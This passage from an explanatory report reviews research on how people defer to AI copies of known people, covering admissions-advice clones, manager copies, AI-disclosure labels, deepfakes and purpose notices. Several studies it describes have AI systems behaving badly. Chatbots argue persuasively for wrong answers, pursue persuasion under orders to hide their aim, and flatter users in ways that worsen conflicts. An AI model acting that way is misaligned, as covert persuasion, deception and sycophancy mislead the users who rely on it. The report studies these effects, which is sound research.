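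The copy suggested ways to think about the choice, such as starting from likely jobs and considering what happens to ordinary graduates. The lists included fields the family had not considered, such as supply-chain management and media operations. The family then weighed them against the student's interests and strengths and let the student decide. The sibling found errors in the extracted data and urged readers to check the details. When one reader asked how to check the tables, the sibling suggested comparing them with the original PDF.

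This family deferred to some of Zhang's principles but not to the copy's conclusions. They could do this because the sibling could afford the records and knew how to process them. Another reader offered to pay the sibling a little for help, so access to the same tools evidently wasn't enough for everyone.

#### A seller who only installed the software

One advertisement promised parents a personal consultation with Zhang at home, but the seller provided only remote installation, setup and instruction. The advertisement appealed to those who knew little about admissions and disliked paying expensive agencies. Packages associated with Zhang's own service cost 11,999 and 17,999 yuan in 2024. The advertisement ended with "I only provide installation services," and students and parents were responsible for the decisions.

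The advertisement used Zhang's name to give parents a reason to defer, then told them to rely on their own judgment. The people who most need an expert are usually the least able to tell whether an AI copy of one is right, and parents who could judge the advice for themselves would have had less reason to want Zhang's.

In Shi and DiFranzo's study, the researcher who interpreted the posts was a computer scientist who had set up a copy of Zhang for relatives and found it hard to judge whether its recommendations were sound. Shi and DiFranzo also cite research by Virk and Liu in which business professionals struggled to find flaws in AI-generated analyses, even with warnings and incentives. Warnings may therefore make users try harder without making them much better at spotting mistakes.

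A parent can easily check an admission score against the official record, but may not notice that the copy left out a more suitable program or gave too much weight to salaries. A copy is therefore safer for suggesting options than for choosing between them. One guide on Xiaohongshu recommended letting the copy ask about budget, location and unacceptable risks before it suggested any programs, then checking its suggestions against official sources. Families can answer those questions themselves, so this approach requires little trust in the copy.

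#### Whose judgment are users following?

A user may think they are deferring to Zhang when the advice reflects their own inclination. One commenter who had tried a copy said it expressed the user's own inclination in Zhang's style. A student who already favored accounting could hear "Zhang" recommend it and become more certain without having received a second opinion. The weight of advice cannot measure this change, because its denominator is zero when the advice matches the first estimate, which leaves the formula undefined. Researchers therefore need to record confidence as well as choices.

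The advice may also come from other living people. Commenters pointed out that admissions policies and job prospects change, and one expected Zhang's expertise to be out of date within "one or two years." One developer proposed collecting other people's experiences and opinions, rewriting them in Zhang's style, and using them to continue fine-tuning the model. This might improve the advice but would make the copy less faithful. Families who trusted Zhang because of his record would be following advice from strangers whose records they didn't know.

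### Why employees might obey a copy they doubt

An AI copy of a manager gives people another reason to follow its advice, because ignoring a manager can have consequences. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held six workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, who wrote short stories about workplaces where managers have AI copies and then discussed the stories. Their answers show what people expect and fear, not how anyone has treated a real copy.

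Participants expected workers to trust a copy of their manager more if they already trusted the manager. One manager thought people would be more open with a copy than with a generic AI agent, because they would be talking to someone they knew. The same manager preferred a copy to a human assistant, who might distort the message. But other managers doubted that a copy could capture what they wanted. One said that a lifetime of experience doesn't fit into a knowledge base. Another worried that even small errors could send a team in the wrong direction until the real manager reversed the decision.

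Both managers and workers thought that employees who refused to deal with a copy would probably lose out to more compliant ones. One worker said it would depend on bargaining power, so people with scarce skills could refuse. Another thought complying could be risky too, because they expected to take the blame if they revised their work on the copy's advice and the changes backfired.

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 60% chance that a copy's advice is wrong. If following wrong advice would cost them 2 units of blame and ignoring right advice would cost 5, the expected costs are

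$$\text{follow: } 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2 \qquad \text{ignore: } 0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$$

The employee is better off following advice they think is probably wrong. If the company blamed them equally for both mistakes, at 5 units each, they could expect 3 units of blame for following the advice and would be better off ignoring it. A company can therefore change how often people follow a copy without changing what they believe about it.

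Someone who follows advice only to avoid blame is obeying rather than deferring, since they haven't adopted the copy's judgment as their own. Researchers can't distinguish obedience from deference using the weight of advice unless they also ask for a private opinion. For example, an employee might first estimate that a project will take 40 days, hear an estimate of 60 from the copy, and put 58 in the official plan while privately believing 45. The weight of advice is 0.9 in the plan but 0.25 in the employee's own judgment.

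Andersson and Elmqvist note that some tools reduce over-reliance on AI by making people think before they accept a recommendation, but argue that these tools could fail or even backfire when doubting the recommendation means doubting a colleague. They would rather give employees an easy way to send unresolved doubts to the real person. Workshop participants suggested a protected right to request a conversation with a human. One manager also imagined deciding in advance which decisions the AI copy could approve. For those decisions, employees would be correct in believing that the manager had approved the answer.

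A copy might also make disagreement easier. Some participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops thought workers could raise concerns with a copy that they wouldn't dare raise with the manager. One worker liked the idea that a copy would keep a record if the manager said different things on different days. Employees' willingness to speak freely would probably depend on who could read their conversations.

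### Warmth, personal context and decisions

Even if a known name makes people like or trust a system more, they may not follow its advice more. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) provides some evidence for this, although the assistant in its experiment had no famous name. The experiment tested two other features that many copies of known people have, a warm manner and answers adapted to the user, and measured trust, opinions and decisions separately.

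In one study, 407 people in the UK were asked to imagine a city planning a new flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The version with personal context explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might get a comparison with hospital work. Some participants got both features and others got neither.

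Neither feature had a detectable effect on trust. Each one alone made the assistant lower confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version. Praise and personal references may have made the assistant seem less competent or too eager to persuade. Or the personal comparisons may have diluted the argument, since they added about 21 words without saying anything new about the budget.

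None of this detectably changed what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it later approved it. Some people might have changed their minds without the assistant, and each of its answers ended by encouraging them to reconsider, but the imbalance suggests that the assistant had considerable influence.

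The experiment can't show whether participants relied on the assistant too much, because the budget question had no correct answer. The decision was also imaginary and had no personal consequences. In the four-week trial of warmer and colder Llama models, participants did report relying slightly more on the warmer models. Repeated conversations may matter, or people may say they rely on a warm system without following its advice more often.

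Participants who thought the assistant was competent were more likely to follow it, but feeling comfortable with it made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the decision, so some people may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it. People who said they knew more about AI were also more likely to follow the assistant, although they rated it as less competent, so trust ratings would have been a poor guide to who relied on it.

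If the link between competence and decisions holds for copies, an expert's name should increase deference more than an actor's. This is consistent with the earlier finding that expert copies gain more competence-based trust. But nobody has tested the prediction by varying the name and recording what people decide.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

No experiment seems to have recorded which advice people follow when a real person's AI copy gives them both right and wrong advice. The closest study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), used unnamed advisers. It reports four experiments with reasoning questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. For the first four discussions, the model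 was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, and the students saw the correct answer after each one.

In the fifth discussion, the model always argued against the student's answer, so it was right about half the time. Students had been unsure about the question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Of the students whose model had been right in every earlier discussion, 95% switched, as did 61% of those whose model had been wrong every time. Across all the groups, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

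Other experiments in the series removed the feedback. When people saw the correct answers, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that a good record no longer made a difference. Users of AI copies are often in this position, because the results of advice can take a long time to appear.

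These experiments probably exaggerate how often people follow bad advice from commercial copies, because the researchers told the model to argue for wrong answers as persuasively as it could. They still show that a system can be very influential without a famous name. In one experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Wade test, in which people preferred answers they thought came from a human. The answer to a reasoning question doesn't depend on who gives it, while employees ask a chief executive questions partly to learn what he thinks. The AI and human advisers also made different arguments, whereas the study of earnings calls varied the label separately from the author.

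*The Decision to Verify* (2026) has nearly the right design for testing whether people defer to an AI copy of a known person. It compares warm and neutral chatbots, recording whether participants choose the chatbot's answer and whether that answer is correct. A researcher could keep these measures but compare a named copy with an unnamed chatbot that gives identical answers, testing both on fans and non-fans of the person.

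Until someone runs such an experiment, the most reasonable assumption is that a name increases reliance on right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The name is the same on every answer, so it can't help a user tell them apart. Whether the extra deference is useful then depends on how often the copy is right when it disagrees with the user. Call this share $p$. If the name makes people follow right answers more often by $a$ and wrong answers more often by $b$, the change in correct decisions on two-option questions is

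$$p \cdot a - (1 - p) \cdot b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the name helps when $p$ is above one half and does harm when it is below. $p$ can be much lower than the copy's overall accuracy. Suppose the copy is right 82% of the time, as in the earlier example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. If the user would be right 70% of the time alone, the copy is right in about 66% of their disagreements. Following it in 10 more of every 100 disagreements would then give the user about 3 more correct decisions. If the user would be right 90% of the time alone, the copy is right in only 34% of their disagreements, and the same extra deference would give the user about 3 fewer correct decisions.

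Someone who knows little about a subject therefore has the most to gain from deferring to an accurate copy, but is also the least able to check whether the copy is accurate. If the copy were right only 60% of the time, even the user who is right 70% of the time alone would make about 2 fewer correct decisions by following it in those 10 extra disagreements.

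## Does saying "this is an AI" change people's reliance?

The simplest way to discourage users from wrongly deferring to an AI copy of a person is to tell them it is an AI. This identity label corrects anyone who thinks the named person is answering, but its effect on their behavior is harder to predict. They might stop using the copy, think less of it but keep asking it questions, or follow its advice as before.

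No one seems to have labeled an AI copy of a real person as AI and measured whether users still followed its advice. Most of the evidence comes from sales bots, invented influencers, unnamed chatbots and faked videos. In these experiments, labels often put people off or lowered their opinion of the source, but usually had much less effect on how much the content influenced them.

### Whether people engage at all

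The most striking result comes from sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot or a human worker made structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same.

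Disclosure reduced sales less when it came late or when the customer already had experience with AI. Far more people have that experience now than in 2019, so the same announcement would probably have a smaller effect today. These were also unsolicited calls, which are easy to hang up on, whereas someone who calls Lennybot has already decided to talk to it.

A much larger experiment, in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, tested computer-generated characters that promote products, known as virtual influencers, on more than 1.8 million consumers. More human-like influencers attracted more engagement. Disclosing that an influencer was AI reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, especially for highly realistic influencers. In a separate online experiment, the researchers traced this drop to disappointment, because the disclosure contradicted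 people's expectations. The ATEEZ fans who found that their prize was a call with an AI had a similar complaint.

Viewers often seem unsure what a virtual influencer is, so a label can tell them something new. *Sponsorship disclosure in virtual influencer marketing* analyzed 48,147 comments and found that users were confused about the influencer's identity. In the field experiment's research, people who had dealt with virtual influencers before reacted differently, engaging more with realistic influencers with a disclosure than with less human-like ones. This comparison doesn't show that the disclosure itself helped, but it suggests that the disappointment fades once people know what to expect.

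A three-second play shows only that someone paused while scrolling. A label that drives people away before they hear the advice reduces their reliance on good advice as well as bad.

Disclosure doesn't always deter people, even when money is at stake. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022) had 1,118 people play an investment game with a software partner. Players could opt out or opt in. If they opted in, the partner could either roll a die, which gave both sides a five-in-six chance of a payoff, or take some money and leave the player with nothing. Before choosing, some players received a message, usually a promise to roll. It came as text, in a stock voice, or in a clone of the player's own voice, made from a statement the player had just read over the phone. Some players also learned that the partner was an AI.

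About 75% of players opted in whether or not they had learned that their partner was an AI. The highest rate, 89.5%, was among those who knew this and heard a clone of their own voice. That rate was significantly higher than for a stock voice, but not significantly higher than for a cloned voice without the disclosure. A follow-up with 666 people linked the extra trust to how closely the voice resembled the player's own. Recognizing Arnold Schwarzenegger's voice is a different kind of familiarity, so the study offers little evidence about copies of famous people.

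Schanke and colleagues suspect that their cloned voices, built from poor phone recordings, sounded artificial enough for players to tell that the partner was an AI without a label. They think the voice in the 2019 sales calls, which offered loan renewals to customers in China, was probably more realistic. Their software also always rolled when it had promised to, so the game didn't test whether disclosure would have protected players from a dishonest partner.

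### How people rate the source

People may value a kind reply less once they learn that AI wrote it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak studied this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, according to the researchers' university, USC. But AI's replies were generally better than the human ones, and the label roughly cancelled out that advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate.

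Later work has confirmed the penalty. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Hebrew University reports that participants rated identical AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that these participants also found the supposedly human replies less empathic the more they suspected AI of editing them.

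Labeling a copy of a relationship coach as an AI may therefore make its sympathetic replies less comforting. The label should matter less to a user who wants a list of interview questions.

An AI label can lower people's ratings without improving their judgment. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. If a label on an AI copy of a known person reduced reliance on right and wrong answers by the same amount, it would improve decisions only where the copy was wrong in more than half of its disagreements with the user.

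Disclosing AI authorship doesn't always lower credibility either. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* reviewed 47 studies of journalism. Of the 28 that reported how AI authorship affected credibility, most found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that labels on misleading posts made people believe the posts less, but a label that mentioned only AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them.

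Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it, as Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that this happened even when participants already suspected AI use. A coach might therefore worry that labeling an AI copy of themselves as AI will hurt their own reputation. However, in an experiment where one player sent another a message, *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* found that disclosing AI's help with the message had no significant effect on either an objective measure of trust or participants' own ratings.

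### How far the content moves people

A user can think less of a source and still accept its arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Each participant read one message, which was labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled.

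The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it changed the gain in support by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% range −1.73 to 1.96). At worst, the label probably removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the messages were.

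Older participants were an exception, as the AI-labeled messages moved them about 3 points less than the human-labeled ones did. The label also described the model as an expert, which may have reassured readers more than a plain "AI-generated" notice would. But two chatbot experiments, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), found that plain AI notices made no meaningful difference.

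Gallegos and colleagues used messages built on evidence, and a reader can assess an argument about student-athletes without knowing who wrote it. Advice from an AI copy of a person may give the user less to assess. Suppose a coach's AI copy tells a subscriber to end a relationship because "I've seen this pattern hundreds of times." If the model made up that sentence, the reason is much weaker than if it came from the coach's own experience. A label might have more effect on this kind of claim than on an argument from evidence, though no one seems to have compared the two.

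#### Two experiments on conspiracy theories

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) gave 955 people a short conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while the researchers told others they were talking to an "expert." Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" conditions.

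"Expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human. When participants in that group later described the conversation, 45% clearly wrote as if they had talked to a person and 21% suspected an AI. The others didn't write enough to tell. Excluding those who had detected the AI didn't change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design but found a different result. Its 554 participants had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. In the main comparison, everyone debated the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew it was an AI, while the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The software added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the human label convincing. Confidence in the theory fell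 by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one.

Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the difference. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that people have become warier of chatbots. Both explanations would matter for AI copies of doctors.

The gap may be too large, however, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. About 182 remained in that group. If the doubters' confidence had fallen by as much as it did in the AI group, the human group's average fall would have been

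$$\frac{182 \times 12.9 + 87 \times 7.1}{269} \approx 11.0$$

and the gap would have shrunk from 5.9 points to 3.9. If the doubters hadn't changed their minds at all, it would have been less than 2. Even with the AI label, the chatbot was persuasive. Confidence rose slightly in a comparison group that discussed the fire department instead.

### When a label has something to correct

These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of a label depends on how many people it surprises and how much the surprise matters to them. Let $s$ be the share of users who stop believing that a human is present when they see the label. Let $d$ be how much that belief had added to the content's influence on them. The label then reduces average influence by about

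$$s \times d$$

Based on Ballot and colleagues' result, $d$ is about 6 points for health conspiracy theories. If half of a health chatbot's users thought they were talking to a human, a label would reduce its average influence by about 3 points. If only 2% of Matthew AI's subscribers thought Hussey was answering, and $d$ were the same, the reduction would be about 0.12 points. The label would still matter a great deal to a mother who mistakes an AI copy of her child for the real one, but users like her would be too rare to change the average much.

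In the policy experiment, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message. The AI label must have changed the minds of many such readers, so $s$ was substantial. Persuasion barely changed, which suggests that $d$ was close to zero. The 2019 sales calls were probably at the other extreme. Most customers would have assumed a person was calling, and many stopped cooperating when they learned otherwise.

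The formula leaves out people who already knew or suspected they were dealing with AI. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that disclosure can lower their trust too, perhaps because an admission looks like an apology. People can also act on suspicion without any label. Zapier's employees, for example, rated answers as less helpful when they thought a bot had written them.

What people learn from an AI label also depends on the content around it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and described some as AI-written. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this description lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. On a service where every reply comes from AI, a label on one reply adds little. On Delphi, where a copy's owner can join a conversation,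 labels could show users which messages are the owner's.

### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

People should ignore a fake confession completely, because it isn't evidence of anything. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether they do in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Two of the experiments used a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered video) in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. The third used one in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, admits she was seen eating a burger.

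Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. All participants then judged whether the person was guilty and explained why. The table shows the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | First experiment (bribe) | Second experiment (bribe) | Third experiment (burger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with the confession inaudible | 12% | 10% | – |
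| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Deepfake with a warning, only viewers who agreed it was fake | 54% | 45% | 50% |

The warning had a large effect, but about half of the people who saw it still relied on the video. Disbelief in the warning can't fully explain this, since the share was similar among viewers who agreed that the video was fake. (In the second experiment, this last group includes some who saw only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

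The invented story may have exaggerated the effect. Participants had to judge a fictional man based on a fake of him that was also fictional, and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility but found no sign of it in participants' explanations.

A general warning lowered people's belief in Carter's guilt even when they watched the real recording, though it didn't make them more likely to think the video was fake. A notice that makes people doubt everything can therefore lead them to discount good evidence as well as bad.

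Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a more explicit warning in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their first experiment, 1,250 people in the UK read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a fake witness accuse a politician. The warning said that the video was a deepfake and that its content was probably false. It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw it still thought him guiltier than people who never watched the video did.

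Even with these results, it can still be reasonable for users of an AI copy to follow labeled advice. Lennybot's suggestion to market peanut brittle to parents can be sensible even if Rachitsky never made it, whereas Carter's confession is worthless unless he made it. An AI copy's statement about what the named person thinks is more like the confession. If the Allaire bot's reply contains objections to a plan, an employee may come to believe that Allaire opposes it, and may keep believing so despite knowing that a model wrote the reply.

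Fake speech can also change how people see a real person. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters, or of the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe but still thought less of the politicians afterward.

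Supporters' opinions fell the most. Fact-checks made viewers doubt the videos more but didn't restore their opinions, though most of the drop had faded by the end of the week. An AI copy that says something offensive could harm the named person in the same way, even among fans who know the person didn't say it. But the researchers chose extreme statements, so an ordinary mistake by a copy would probably do less harm.

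### Repeated reminders in companion apps

Some rules for companion chatbots, including laws in New York and California, call for regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that such reminders could be ineffective or even harmful, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026).

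They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway. Neuro-sama's fans are an example. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so if a reminder that the chatbot is an AI encouraged people to confide, it could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken.

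Reminders that a chatbot is an AI might also make lonely people feel worse if they interrupt a comforting conversation with the fact that nobody is there. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They mention a young person who died by suicide and who wrote in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot.

The argument that users already know is stronger than the argument that reminders harm them. People get attached to chatbots even when they know they are talking to software, so knowing doesn't prevent attachment, but this doesn't show what happens when an app repeats the fact every few hours. A single message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death. One of the two researchers' explanations also assumes that users find it comforting that the chatbot isn't human, while the other assumes that they find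 it painful. Both could be true of the same person on different days, which supports the researchers' suggestion that apps should pause reminders at some moments.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning users of companion chatbots to get no reminders, one reminder at the start, or reminders at regular intervals. It would need to track loneliness and dependence for at least a month, as earlier chatbot trials have done, and watch for distress in people who were already isolated. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers also want studies of how best to word the reminders.

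The wording of a reminder could be especially important for AI copies of people. A subscriber to Matthew AI learns nothing from being reminded that it is an AI, because "AI" is already in its name. A daughter talking to a copy of her dead father learns nothing new either, but the reminder may make her think of his death again. She might prefer a clear explanation before the first conversation to a notice in the middle of one.

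### What the label leaves unsaid

A Matthew AI subscriber can accept a label saying "this is an AI" and still believe that Matthew Hussey has checked the answers and would agree with them. Pan's livestream study and the digital Hugh Jackman experiments suggest that a real person's identity keeps some of its value even when people know they are dealing with AI.

A label might still weaken the approval belief indirectly. According to Altay and Gilardi, people distrust AI-labeled headlines because they assume AI did all the work. Some users of a copy may likewise take "AI" to mean no one has checked the answers. They would usually be right about a copy like AI Andrew, whose conversations Andrew Ng doesn't review. But the named person's photograph and endorsement suggest the opposite, and it isn't clear which impression is stronger.

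Telling people that a human was involved may not restore their trust. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or both. They rated advice labeled as coming from both as less reliable and less empathic than advice labeled as coming from a human alone, and no better than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone. The differences were modest, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The human was anonymous, so Koff's patients may respond differently to advice she helped prepare.

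Labels can also mislead people about what a person has approved. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. If a coach's company labels its chatbot but not its AI-written emails, subscribers who have learned to look for the label may conclude that the coach wrote the emails.

The wording of a label can even encourage users to believe that the AI answers as the person would. "An AI version of Matthew Hussey" tells users that Hussey isn't answering, but it also suggests that the answers resemble his. Researchers could measure this by asking users who see the label and users who don't whether Hussey is answering, whether he has checked the answer and whether he would say the same thing. Suppose the label cut the share who thought he was answering from 5% to 1%, but 40% still thought he had checked the answer and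 70% still thought he would agree with it. Nearly everyone would know they were talking to an AI, but many would still be following its advice because they thought Hussey supported it.

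## Do notices about purpose, payment and flattery work better?

A subscriber who knows that Matthew AI is software may still not know whether its owner wants it to give sound advice, keep people subscribed or sell them a course. A purpose disclosure tells users what the people behind a system have set it up to achieve, and for whom. A payment notice covers one part of this by identifying who earns money from a recommendation. A flattery notice warns that the system tends to agree with whoever is using it.

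No one seems to have tested any of these notices on an AI copy of a real person. The closest evidence comes from studies of unnamed chatbots and older research on advertising, including celebrity posts. In one experiment, telling people a chatbot's purpose cut its influence by half, while an identity label on the same chatbot made no difference. Warnings about flattery and sponsorship had much less effect. People who resist a chatbot may also reject its good advice along with the bad.

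### What happens when people notice persuasion

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people gradually learn how others try to influence them and use this knowledge when they notice an attempt. Noticing an attempt can change how they interpret a message. A listener might take a podcaster's praise for a magnesium supplement as a friendly tip until they learn that the podcaster owns the brand. They might then look for flaws in the claim, trust the podcaster less, or reject the advice because they dislike being steered. But noticing persuasion doesn't always lead to resistance, since the listener might also decide that the pitch is fair and buy the supplement.

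*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on paid messages inside ordinary media content, such as product mentions in blogs. Disclosing the sponsorship made people more resistant, lowered their opinion of the brand and the source, and made the content seem less credible.

The meta-analysis separates recognizing that something is an advertisement from understanding that someone is trying to persuade you. Recognition only helped people remember the brand, while understanding only changed what they thought of it. If this applies to AI copies, the word "Sponsored" beside a recommendation could make the product more memorable without making anyone more careful. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall effects of disclosure, though, because it relies on how people's responses were related.

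A notice also needs to tell people something they don't already know. *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa, 2017) tested a "Sponsored" label on Facebook posts. The label affected people's use of persuasion knowledge only when a celebrity had shared the post, not when the brand had, presumably because people already know that a brand's own post is an advertisement. An AI copy of a doctor is more like the celebrity, because users come for medical advice and may not expect a sales pitch.

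Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's review of 21 studies, *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, found that awareness of disclosure labels was rather low, although people who noticed them did draw on what they knew about persuasion. The effects on purchase intentions were inconclusive. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) found that a label produced more distrust when people had also read a separate warning about promotional messages or already knew more about how media work.

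### A chatbot that revealed its instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr report the most direct test of a purpose disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy proposals. The researchers told everyone that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. They instructed the chatbot to win support with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. Participants rated the policy before and after a conversation of two to six rounds.

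One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both stating that the participant was talking to an AI. A third group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion." This card also included the position the chatbot would argue for, a quotation of its instructions, and a statement that it had orders to conceal its aim. The chatbot was identical in all three groups, and its software had no information about which notice a participant had seen.

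| | No notice | AI label | AI label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Said they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The AI label had almost no false beliefs to correct, because nearly everyone in the group without a notice knew they were talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of them remembered a label that wasn't there. In the formula from the previous section, $s$ was close to zero. The label's effect on persuasion was 0.06 points after adjusting for participants' first ratings, and the 90% range excluded effects much larger than 2 points in either direction.

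Revealing the purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% range 4.4 to 9.3). Estimated persuasion was lower on all 60 policies. Participants also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier.

The transcripts suggest that many participants did resist persuasion. People who saw the purpose disclosure were about twice as likely to disagree openly during the conversation, and they wrote slightly more messages. They argued rather than disengaging, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. Some participants may still have reported less change than they experienced, because people don't like to admit that a chatbot persuaded them after a warning.

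#### Would it work as well on a commercial copy?

The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The most alarming may have been that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal. An AI copy of a coach that openly recommends the coach's courses may have no such instruction, and an honest notice about it would then be milder and perhaps less effective.

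Participants also saw the notice in only one conversation. They couldn't leave the card for ten seconds, and a banner during the chat kept reminding them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Someone who talks to a copy every morning would probably stop reading such notices. Even in the experiment, only 79% of those who saw the purpose disclosure correctly recalled it afterward. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who took it in, which suggests that a notice people remember could reduce persuasion more. The effect could also be larger outside the experiment because participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, while a person at home could read the notice and close the app.

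The disclosure also harmed the reputation of the campaign behind the chatbot. Participants considered its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label had no such effect. An expert who wants to sell things through a copy therefore has a reason to prefer an AI label to a notice that reveals the sales goal, because the label loses little goodwill and barely reduces the copy's influence.

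### A warning about flattery

A copy can also mislead people through sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to flatter users and take their side even when they are wrong. This matters for copies of relationship coaches, whose subscribers often describe only their own side of a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the conflict than people whose AI didn't flatter them.

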